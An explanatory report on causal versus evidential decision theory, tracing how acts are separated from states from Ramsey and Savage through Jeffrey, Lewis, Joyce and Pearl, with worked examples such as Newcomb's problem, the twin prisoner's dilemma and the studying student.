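# How causal decision theory separates the agent from the world, and where the separation fails

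## What is causal decision theory, and how does it separate the agent from the world?

Causal decision theory (CDT) is a philosophical theory of rational choice in which an agent, the one making the choice, should judge each available act by what it would cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a being who can predict people's choices. Its main rival is evidential decision theory (EDT), in which an agent should judge an act by how good the world probably is, given that the agent does it. The two theories give the same answer for most everyday decisions, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good or bad that it doesn't cause.

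Both theories start by separating the agent from the world. The agent has a set of acts to choose from. The world is already in some state, and that state and the chosen act together determine what the agent gets.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the division with a person deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. Taking it and leaving it are her two *acts*, the things she can choose now. Rain and no rain are the two *states*, the ways the world might be, apart from her act, that affect how the walk turns out. Each act in each state leads to an *outcome*, such as getting wet.

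The agent does not know which state holds, but she has a *credence* in each one, which is a degree of belief written as a probability. She also prefers some outcomes to others, and an outcome's *utility* is a number that measures how strongly she prefers it. Utilities need not stand for money or pleasure, and her preferences need not be selfish.

| | It rains (credence 0.6) | It does not rain (credence 0.4) |
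|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and unencumbered: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, weighted by the probabilities. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes were worth 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, she would rank them the same way, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

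This table is uncontroversial because carrying an umbrella neither causes rain nor gives any evidence about it. Choices are harder to analyze when the act affects the state or gives evidence about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he had better not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it. He is using a reasonable principle called *dominance*, which is that if one act does better than another in every state, one should choose it. His mistake is to treat passing as independent of what he does, when studying makes it more likely.

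So dominance requires states that are in some sense independent of the act, and CDT and EDT disagree about which sense. Independence could mean that the act does not influence the state or, more strictly, that the act is not even evidence about it. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss does not influence the second.

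### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that separates these two senses, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A being with an excellent record of predicting such choices has already predicted this one. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this but not what the being predicted.

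| | Predicted: one box | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so almost always find $1 million in it, while people who take both almost always get only $1,000. An agent who is confident in the predictor should expect the same for herself. The argument for taking both is that the prediction has already been made, so her choice can't change whether the million is in the box. Either way, taking both gets her $1,000 more than taking one.

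Martin Gardner presented Newcomb's problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and readers wrote in with their answers. His column the following year, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, carried Nozick's comments on their letters. Of the first 148 correspondents who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, five proposed some way of cheating, and four held that no such predictor could exist. Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In a 2020 survey, 39.0 per cent favoured taking two boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

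Many one-boxers objected that dominance does not apply, since the agent's choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains. Nozick had considered restricting dominance in this way in his original paper and rejected it, using an example that is still one of the clearest arguments on the causal side. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their mid-thirties, and the same gene brings a tendency towards scholarship. T did not have the gene. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because that would be evidence that T was his father, since the choice can change people's estimates of who his father was but not the fact itself.

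Nozick cautioned that a clear case does not settle a hard case that resembles it, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. A one-boxer can therefore agree about the baseball player and still ask why the predictor is the same sort of thing as a gene.

### The twins

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, can raise the same problem in a less fanciful way than a predictor of this kind. Two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the two are psychological twins, who think alike and know it, then a twin who cooperates has strong evidence that the other is cooperating too. Her choice does not cause the other's, because the twins have no contact.

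Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that this is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In his version, each prisoner may take $1,000 or decline it, and declining gives the *other* prisoner $1,000,000. Each prisoner's payoffs are then the same as in the table above, with "my twin declines" in place of "predicted: one box". Lewis argued that Newcomb's problem doesn't require an actual prediction, only that the million depends on some process that could have been used to predict the agent and that the agent's act doesn't influence. One such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in the same predicament and watch what it does. A like-minded fellow prisoner is a replica of a sort, and is easy to find.

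The replica need not be a reliable predictor. Lewis calculated that the two ways of reasoning conflict once the agent thinks the replica is right, on average, more than 50.05 per cent of the time, provided that value is proportional to money. A million is so much more than a thousand that even a slight correlation between the agent's choice and the million outweighs the sure thousand. Someone who dismisses the predictor as science fiction still has to say what to do when facing a person a little like herself, and Lewis thought such dilemmas "deplorably common in real life".

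### Doing good and getting good news

EDT recommends taking one box and cooperating with the twin, because the agent considers how probable each outcome is given that she does the act, and so counts the act as evidence. CDT recommends taking both boxes and not cooperating, because these acts leave her better off whatever the box contains and whatever the twin does. Lewis accepted CDT's recommendations however reliable the predictor and however alike the twins. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow says that on CDT an agent should do her best to improve the world she finds herself in, while on EDT she should give herself good news about it. Causal decision theorists object that managing the news in this way can favour an act that makes things worse merely because the act is evidence of something good.

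Critics usually ask why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Nozick pointed out that someone who takes both boxes on grounds of dominance expects to get only $1,000. She holds that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that a two-boxer whose opaque box was empty could not have won the million, since taking only that box would have left her with nothing. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner's column, similarly argued that the one-boxer mistakenly compares the average takings of two groups of people instead of the two payoffs open to a single person.

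The reply does not fully answer the objection. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, an agent who has come to think that she will take both boxes has no intelligible aim that would justify doing so. Her only possible aim is to get more than she would by taking one box, and the paper objects to this comparison with a choice she is not going to make. A causal decision theorist will answer that choosing well consists in comparing what she does with what she could have done instead. Neither side can persuade the other by pointing to the bank balances, because they disagree about which comparison of balances matters.

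According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can agree that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, because the disposition would cause a favourable prediction. She can also admit that a two-boxer prepared badly, but she maintains that once the prediction has been made, taking both boxes is still the rational act.

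### Four assumptions

The causal argument compares acts while holding the contents of the opaque box fixed. To do this, the agent has to separate her choice from everything else, which requires four assumptions. These assumptions are this report's summary, not axioms from the literature, and some causal decision theorists would amend one or more.

1. *The credence in each state is the same whichever act the agent is weighing.* An agent who is 30 per cent confident that the million is there uses 30 per cent in both rows of the table. She does so even though she would become much less confident on learning that she had taken both boxes. The basic rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, draws on the same information for all the options, which excludes the information that she carries out any particular one.

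2. *The agent treats the act as if the state did not produce it.* In the usual telling of Newcomb's problem, some earlier condition of the agent leads both to her choice and to the prediction. When she considers the act she is less likely to choose, she does not also imagine that the earlier condition was different. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman at the edge of a cliff. Perhaps she would jump only if she had a parachute, but she should not conclude that if she were to jump, a parachute would break her fall. *Causal Decision Theory is false* makes this the centre of its attack, on the ground that CDT attends only to the effects of an act and never to its causes.

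3. *The agent exists whatever it does, and knows which person, at which time, is choosing.* The first half is easy to miss because the tables take it for granted. In the framework of the umbrella example, every possibility is one in which the agent performs exactly one of the acts, so there is an agent in every cell. The second half shows in how decision theorists represent an act. They use a "centred world", a possible world with a marker on it for who the agent is and where and when the decision arises. The walker may be unsure about the rain, but she is not unsure which walker she is.

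4. *The agent chooses only one present act, and everything else belongs to the world, including the agent's own later choices.* On a common view, an agent should compare only options under her *direct control*, which she can adopt at will and at once. She cannot adopt a whole sequence of choices in this way, because she has to make each one when its time comes. Someone deciding whether to bring a box of chocolates home must therefore treat "I will eat them all tonight" as a forecast, on the same footing as a forecast of rain.

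Causal decision theorists do not hold that the human will is independent of nature, and CDT does not need that assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an agent should adopt the "pretense" while deliberating that her will produces her act independently of her basic desires and aversions. It reports a similar proposal by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, from 1996, that she should pretend her act is free of causal influence. Calling this a pretense suggests that CDT's proponents do not believe it is literally true. The standard explanation of the predictor's success also assumes that choices have causes, and Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains.

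The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov wrote to Gardner's column that he would take both boxes without hesitation. He described himself as a determinist, but he was ready to give up a million dollars to register a vote for free will, however futile. A causal decision theorist instead takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. Her argument holds even if her choice was predictable from her brain a week earlier, because it depends only on her choice having no influence on what is in the box.

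The pretence is useful, as the case of the man with the uncertain father shows. He wants to know what a career in baseball would do for him. The gene that might have drawn him towards books is not part of the answer, so he ignores the causes of his choice and considers only its effects. How much an agent loses by ignoring those causes depends on the case. The walker loses nothing, because the chance of rain is the same however she came to pick up the umbrella. With Newcomb's boxes, an evidential decision theorist will say that the pretence costs the agent nearly a million dollars. A causal decision theorist will say that if the box was empty, she could not have got the million by choosing differently.

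## How did expected utility theory come to treat acts and states as separate?

Causal decision theorists inherited the division between acts and states from the American statistician Leonard Savage, who made it the basis of a theory of rational choice in 1954. Parts of the theory go back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, in the 1920s. Both men wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something, and weren't considering cases with predictors or twins. Bets measure belief most simply when the person can't affect what the bet is about.

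### Ramsey's bets

In his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), Ramsey took a degree of belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it, and not a feeling of greater or lesser intensity. His measure was a refinement of an old one, which is to propose a bet and see what odds the person will accept. Each bet gives her α if a proposition p is true and β if p is false, where α and β are things she values. If P(p) is her credence in p and U is her utility, the bet is worth

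P(p) × U(α) + (1 − P(p)) × U(β).

Ramsey thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting". Going to the station is a bet that the train will run, and someone who doubted it enough would stay at home. Suppose catching the train is worth 10 to a traveller, a wasted walk −5 and staying at home 0. Going then has an expected value of 15 × P(p) − 5, where P(p) is her credence that the train will run, so her credence must be at least a third if she goes.

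This inference works because whether the train runs doesn't depend on whether she sets out. If the driver took the train out only when he saw her coming, her walk to the station would show how much she trusted the driver, rather than the probability she gave, while still at home, to the train running.

*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) compares Ramsey's model to a bank of switches. The person is free to set each switch on or off, which amounts to taking or refusing a bet, and the pattern of settings reveals her credences. The model cannot include her credence about how she will set a switch, because a bet on her present act only adds a reward to one of the settings.

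Three years later, in the 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey gave a reason for this special treatment of the present act. He considered someone who reasons "If I do p, q will result". On one reading, this means only that either she does not do p or q is true. But whether she does p is "something it is within our power to make true or false", not something she is trying to discover, as it would be in an ordinary either-or statement. She can therefore have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p.

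In a footnote he allowed one exception. A person can treat her own future act as a question of fact ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by dissociating herself from her future self. This is already close to how causal decision theorists treat a present act as something to choose and later acts as something to forecast.

Ramsey also used present intentions to distinguish the past from the future. The past is what we can know about without knowing what we now intend. In Newcomb's problem, an agent could still learn about the past without knowing her present intention, by looking in the box. But her intention would also be good evidence about what the predictor had put there.

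### Lotteries

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954), Savage credits the modern theory of utility to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), a person chooses among lotteries. A lottery is a list of prizes with a probability for each, and the probabilities are given, as they are for a fair roulette wheel.

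Utility is easy to measure when the probabilities are given. Suppose a person likes A best and C least, and is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then B has utility 0.7. Without given probabilities, Ramsey had to work out both credences and utilities from the same choices.

Lotteries of this kind don't need states. We could describe studying for an exam as a lottery with a 0.8 chance of passing, and not studying as a lottery with a 0.3 chance. These descriptions leave out why the chances differ. Perhaps studying helps, or perhaps the people who study are the ones who would have passed anyway.

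### Savage's omelette

Savage wanted to derive the probabilities from a person's preferences, as Ramsey had, rather than take them as given, so he needed something for the probabilities to be about. He called it the *world*, meaning whatever the person is concerned with, such as one egg or a dozen. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. He called an outcome a *consequence* and defined an *act* as a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

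Savage's example is a husband who offers to finish making an omelette. His wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies beside it.

| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
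| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelette |

An act in Savage's sense is a whole row of this table. He saw no point in distinguishing two acts that had the same consequences in every state.

Savage then laid down postulates for a rational person's preferences among acts. He proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as if she had a probability p(s) for each state s and a utility u for each consequence. In the simple case of finitely many states, she likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

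Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(g(s)),

where Σ means adding up over all the states. The important thing here is that the same p(s) appears on both sides. If breaking the egg into the bowl could turn it rotten, the husband would need a higher credence in "rotten" for that row than for the others, and the formula has no place for a second number.

Savage's definitions of state, consequence and act don't require that acts have no effect on states. Later economists have added that requirement. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper, 2016) says that the agent's actions should not affect which state occurs, and cites the economist Mark Machina for this.

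The *sure-thing principle*, one of Savage's guiding ideas, also depends on acts not influencing states. Suppose a businessman is considering a property whose value to him depends on the next presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he buys without waiting to find out. Like dominance, this reasoning can fail if buying the property changes who wins.

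Savage answered the objection that his tables were too simple by adding states or enlarging the acts. If the husband doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette, Savage used four states instead of two, one for each combination of whether the egg is rotten and whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette. One decision might also lead to another, since a husband who ruins the omelette must choose something else for breakfast. Savage handled this by enlarging the acts to include plans such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". He therefore treated a later choice as part of a plan the person picks now, while some causal decision theorists treat it as part of the world.

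Taken to its limit, Savage's approach gives a person one decision, which is how to live the rest of her life in every possible circumstance. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a demand on real people, who can't plan a picnic that way. In practice they isolate a *small world*, a simplified problem that ignores most distinctions between states. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible may treat each car as a sure thing, although the convertible is worth much less to him if his holiday in the sun falls through. So a consequence in a small world is really another gamble. Savage could not give general rules for choosing small worlds and thought it a matter of judgement and experience.

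Part of that judgement is choosing states that the act does not affect. "Jones's car breaks down this year" would be a poor choice of state, because whether that happens depends on which car he buys.

One of Savage's examples of a world is the entire past, present and future history of the universe. His main objection to always using it was that it is vague, but a complete history also includes what the agent does. If the state is a history in which the husband throws the egg away, it does not determine what would have happened if he had broken it into the bowl. States therefore have to leave out the agent's act if every act is to have a consequence in every state.

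Savage's separation of states from consequences also had a problem. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, recounts a letter that the game theorist Robert Aumann sent to Savage in January 1971. In Aumann's example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, since the money would be worth little to him without her. An observer who inferred his credences from his bets would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to live than to die.

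Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious, but replied that he could imagine that the lady "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". Karni finds it far-fetched that people imagine such things when they make decisions. The difficulty arises because her death is both a state of the world and something that happens to her husband, while Savage's model requires it to be one or the other.

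### The student's mistake

The student who thinks studying is wasted effort is using a table in Savage's form. Suppose he values passing at 100 and studying at −10.

| | He passes | He fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Do not study | 100 | 0 |

If the student's credence in passing is p, studying is worth 100p − 10 and not studying is worth 100p. Not studying comes out 10 higher whatever p is, so a better estimate of his chances won't help him. His mistake is to use the same p whether or not he studies.

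In the lecture notes *Lecture 3*, Savage's natural reply is that the student has picked the wrong states, because states have to be independent of acts. The notes add that Savage's framework has no good way to express this as probabilistic independence. It assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so it doesn't define the probability of passing given that the student studies. The student therefore has to know already which states of the world his acts don't affect.

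### States that list what each act would lead to

One way to find suitable states is to put whatever the agent doesn't know into the state, as Savage did with the question about rotten eggs. The student doesn't know what would happen if he studied or if he didn't, so each state specifies both results. Formally, a state is a function from acts to results, so with n results and m acts there are nᵐ states. Schipper finds this construction in 1970s work by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who attributed it to another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey.

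With two acts and two results, there are four states. Suppose the student has credence 0.3 that he would pass regardless, 0.5 that he would pass only if he studied, and 0.2 that he would fail regardless. He gives no credence to the fourth, in which he would pass only if he did not study.

| | Pass regardless (0.3) | Pass only if he studies (0.5) | Pass only if he does not study (0) | Fail regardless (0.2) |
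|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | 90 | −10 | −10 |
| Do not study | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Studying is worth 0.3 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30, so he should study. He can no longer argue that studying is wasted effort in every state, because in the second column he passes only if he studies.

The credences are the same in both rows, as Savage's formula requires. The states now describe how studying would affect his result. Studying raises his chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.8, but it doesn't change whether he is the sort of student who would pass only by studying.

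Karni recommends building states this way and applies the method to the omelette. Breaking the egg into the bowl and breaking it into a saucer are two ways of inspecting it, and each can come out well or badly. This gives four states, including two in which the inspections would disagree. Savage's table leaves those two out, which amounts to assuming both inspections are infallible. Karni prefers to leave that judgement to the person making the decision. He also drops Savage's distinction between throwing away a good egg and throwing away a rotten one, because a husband who never looks at the egg can't tell which he has done.

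Karni concedes, however, that nobody can ever fully observe which of these states is true. A state lists what would happen under every act, and the agent performs only one. A patient who has an operation at Johns Hopkins cannot find out how the same operation would have gone at the Mayo Clinic. If the student studies and passes, he learns that he was in the first or the second column but not which. This is a serious problem for measuring credences by betting, since nobody could settle a bet on "he would pass only if he studied" after he has studied and passed.

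The objection matters less for the student's decision. Suppose his credences in the four states were 0.24, 0.56, 0.06 and 0.14 instead. He would still have a 0.8 chance of passing if he studied and a 0.3 chance if he did not, so the two acts would still be worth 70 and 30. No evidence from a single exam could settle which set of credences is better, but he doesn't need to settle that to choose.

Schipper also raises a difficulty with Savage's theorem. To derive credences from preferences, Savage needs the person to have preferences among all functions from states to consequences, including many that no one could carry out. If the only consequences are a pass and a fail, there are sixteen such functions on the student's four states. One of them gives him a pass in every state, even the state in which he fails whatever he does.

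Schipper calls such acts incoherent and counts only four of the sixteen as coherent. Keeping only those four leaves us far fewer preferences from which to infer anyone's beliefs, but keeping all sixteen means asking people how they would choose among impossible options. The repaired states are therefore better suited to deciding what to do given credences we already have than to deriving credences from choices, which was Savage's project.

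### Acts that change the odds

Economists often handle influence more directly, by letting the probabilities vary with the act. The formula for the value of an act f becomes

Σ p_f(s) × u(f(s)),

where p_f(s) is the probability of state s if the agent does f. The student can go back to his two original states, pass and fail, and use 0.8 in one row and 0.3 in the other. This again makes studying worth 70 and not studying worth 30, and he doesn't have to consider what would have happened if he had acted otherwise.

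Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, suggests that the economist Jacques Drèze, in 1961, may have been the first to connect this idea with *moral hazard*. Economists use the term for situations in which an agent's conduct affects the odds of the events that matter. A standard example is a company manager, whose decisions affect the likely level of profit.

Such agents don't satisfy Savage's postulates. The student who prefers to study would be 10 better off not studying, whether he is going to pass or fail. His preference therefore violates the sure-thing principle when the states are "pass" and "fail", even though it is sensible.

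Baccelli adds that effort usually lowers the agent's utility, so both the utilities and the probabilities should vary with the act. The two kinds of variation can cancel out. Suppose a good year is worth 100 to the manager and a bad year 0, and hard work raises the chance of a good year from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers her utility by 10. Working hard then has an expected utility of 60 − 10 = 50, the same as not working hard. She would be indifferent between the two, as would a manager who thought hard work affected neither her utility nor the chance of a good year. So even when someone's choices fit Savage's postulates, we can't conclude that she believes her acts have no effect on the states.

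### Jeffrey's propositions

Richard Jeffrey went further in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) and gave up the sharp division between acts, states and consequences. As Skyrms (1990) explains, Savage defines probabilities on states alone, while Jeffrey defines both probability and value on a single set of propositions. "I study" and "I pass" are both propositions of this sort, and the agent can have a credence in either. The value of an act A is

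Σ P(S | A) × U(S and A),

where P(S | A) is the agent's credence in S given that she does A. This takes up Ramsey's "degree of belief in q given p", but Ramsey had held that the agent needs no definite degree of belief in p itself.

In the student's case, Jeffrey's formula again gives 70 and 30, and he can use "pass" and "fail" as his states without first checking that they are independent of what he does. Jeffrey's formula became the standard one in evidential decision theory.

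The distinction between acts and states comes back when someone applies the theory. Skyrms points out that the agent still has to identify the propositions she can make true at will, and that this takes causal judgement. A student can make "I study" true at will but not "I pass", although she would like both to be true.

Savage's acts are also hard to translate into Jeffrey's propositions. In *Overlapping acts*, Schwarz discusses Jeffrey's suggestion that a Savage act is a conjunction of "if" statements, one for each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl would be "if the egg is good, I get a six-egg omelette, and if it is rotten, I get no omelette and lose five good eggs". The philosopher James Joyce objected that if the egg is good, any way of getting a six-egg omelette makes the whole conjunction true. Read this way, the "if" statements don't record what breaking the egg would lead to in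 the state that doesn't obtain. Schwarz was not persuaded that this objection rules the suggestion out.

### Influence and correlation

All these methods lead the student to study. They lead to different choices when an act is a sign of a state but does not influence it.

A second student has an exam that tests only what he has picked up over the year, so studying the night before makes no difference. The people who study the night before are mostly conscientious students who have worked all year. For him, only two of the four states are possible, "pass regardless" and "fail regardless". His overall credence in passing is 0.5, but it is 0.8 given that he studies and 0.3 given that he doesn't.

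| | First student: study | First student: do not study | Second student: study | Second student: do not study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same credence in each state for both acts | 70 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Credence in each state given the act | 70 | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Both rows use the repaired states, the top with Savage's formula and the bottom with Jeffrey's. The rows match for the first student, provided that his decision to study is no evidence about which state he is in, but they differ for the second. By Savage's formula, the second student should stay in bed, since he would lose 10 by studying and gain nothing. By Jeffrey's, he should study, because studying would be good news about how hard he has worked all year.

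The repair ensures that neither student's act influences his state, but the second student's act is still evidence about which state he is in. Listing what each act would lead to doesn't settle whether he should use a credence of 0.5 in both rows of his table, or 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. An agent facing Newcomb's boxes has the same problem. "The million is there whichever boxes I take" is a state of the repaired kind, and taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is true.

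## How does causal decision theory hold the world fixed while the act varies?

For the second student, causal decision theorists use a credence of 0.5 in both rows of his table. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding figure is the agent's credence that the predictor expected her to take one box, which we can call q. If she values money in proportion to its amount, the two acts are worth

- one box: q × 1,000,000
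- both boxes: q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one box for every value of q. For instance, at q = 0.5, taking both is worth $501,000 and taking one is worth $500,000.

EDT weights each payoff by the credence in the corresponding prediction given the act. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, calculates the results for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

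The two theories can still agree about the value of one act. If an agent is sure that she will take both boxes, her q is 0.01, so CDT values taking both at $11,000, as EDT does. The theories then differ only about the value of taking one box, which she is not going to do. CDT values it at $10,000 and EDT at $990,000.

Causal decision theorists agree on the calculation with q, but they explain in several ways why q stays the same in both rows. Each explanation places the boundary between agent and world differently.

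### What would happen if

In 1972, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to Lewis that an agent should use the probabilities of certain "if" statements. The value of an act A becomes

Σ P(A □→ S) × U(A and S),

where A □→ S means "if I did A, S would be the case". On Stalnaker's account, such a statement is true if S holds in the nearest possible world in which the agent does A.

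By this calculation, the first student has a 0.8 chance of passing if he studies and 0.3 if he doesn't, and the second has a 0.5 chance either way. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already made the prediction, so "if I took one box, the prediction would have been one box" and "if I took both boxes, the prediction would have been one box" both have probability q.

Gibbard and Harper developed this proposal in a 1978 paper. They distinguished between an act's news value, which is calculated with conditional probabilities, and its utility, which is calculated with the probabilities of "if" statements and measures how well the act serves the agent's goals.

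Lewis thought each side in Newcomb's problem relied on a different kind of "if". In a passage Price quotes, he says one-boxers are convinced by "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by the thought that if they took only one box, they would be a thousand dollars poorer than they will be after taking both.

Even the second kind of "if" is ambiguous. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, considers someone who has taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and come away with $1,000. Many people would agree that if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would be a millionaire. Many would also agree that that box would still have been empty. CDT needs the latter reading, which holds fixed everything except her choice and whatever her choice influences. So this version of the theory separates the agent from the world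 by how it interprets "if".

Chance causes another problem. Suppose you can pay $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, but there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would land. If so, "if I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "if I took the bet, I would lose $100" both have probability zero. The formula then gives the bet a value of zero, as if it were no worse than refusing.

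### What the agent can't influence

Skyrms avoided this problem by dividing the world into two parts. K is a full specification of the factors that the agent can't influence, and C is a specification of factors that she may influence. The value of an act is

Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | K and A) × U(C and K and A)].

The outer sum runs over the possible Ks and the inner sum over the Cs. The agent's credence in each K is the same for every act, as in Savage's formula, while her credence in each C depends on the act, as in Jeffrey's. In the bet, the coin's fairness belongs to K and how it lands belongs to C. The bet is then worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −$99.50, so you should refuse it.

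Lewis's 1981 version has a simpler formula:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A).

K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a full specification of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. For the first student, one such hypothesis might be that his chance of passing would be 0.8 if he studied and 0.3 if he didn't. Newcomb's problem has two. On one, the agent would get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. On the other, she would get nothing for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

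Lewis wrote that an agent's dependency hypotheses "specify his influence over other things, but over them he has no influence". In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is still evidence for the hypothesis that the opaque box contains the million. But Lewis required only that the hypotheses be causally independent of the act, so the agent's credence q in that hypothesis is the same when evaluating either act.

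He also assumed that every option is compatible with every dependency hypothesis. If a hypothesis included "the agent takes both boxes", the utility of taking one box under that hypothesis would be undefined, and the formula would give no answer. So K can't specify the act, just as Savage's states couldn't. This is harder to guarantee if the past and the laws of nature already determine what the agent does.

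### Moving probability and cutting arrows

James Joyce, like Howard Sobel before him, built the separation into the probabilities. His method, *imaging*, moves the probability of each possible world to the world that would have been actual if the agent had done act A.

Suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

| | Credence now | Credence given that she takes one box | Credence imaged on taking one box |
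|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Takes one box, box empty | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Takes both, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes both, box empty | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

To get the middle column, we discard the last two rows and scale up the first two so that they sum to 1. For imaging, we instead move the 0.005 in the third row to the first row and the 0.495 in the fourth row to the second, because taking one box would not have changed what was in it. The probability of the million therefore stays at 0.5.

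Joyce preferred this method partly because he doubted that there is always a fact about what the chances would have been. His example is a child you never had. There seems to be no such thing as the objective chance that she would have become a dentist, but Lewis's hypotheses must specify such chances when the agent cares about the result.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do-operator* achieves the same separation with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation* (Papineau 2025) quotes Pearl's example of a garden sprinkler, in which the season affects whether the sprinkler is on. Seeing the sprinkler on is evidence about the season, but turning it on yourself is not. To calculate P(s | do(a)), the probability of s if we set the act to a, we remove the arrows that lead into the act and keep those that lead out of it.

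In Newcomb's problem, the agent's earlier disposition has one arrow to her choice and another to the prediction. Once we remove the arrow to her choice, the choice carries no information about her disposition. So P(million | do(one box)) equals P(million), which is q. The arrow from the first student's studying to his passing remains, so do(study) still gives him a 0.8 chance of passing.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT recommend the same acts in cases that meet their background assumptions. Gallow identifies some of these assumptions. Lewis's formula agrees with Stalnaker's if there is always a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. Joyce's agrees with Lewis's if there is always a fact about the chances each act would produce, and if the agent has no crystal ball or other unusual evidence about the future.

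### Why the choice of states matters

The formulas of Skyrms and Lewis work only if we choose suitable states. Suppose we define the states in Newcomb's problem by whether the prediction is correct, rather than by what the prediction was. Let r be the agent's credence that the prediction is correct.

| | Prediction right (r) | Prediction wrong (1 − r) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
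| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

If we use the same r in both rows, taking one box is worth 1,000,000r and taking both is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r. Taking one box is then better whenever r is more than 0.5005. At r = 0.99, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, the same as on EDT. Lewis calculated the same threshold for when the two ways of reasoning conflict.

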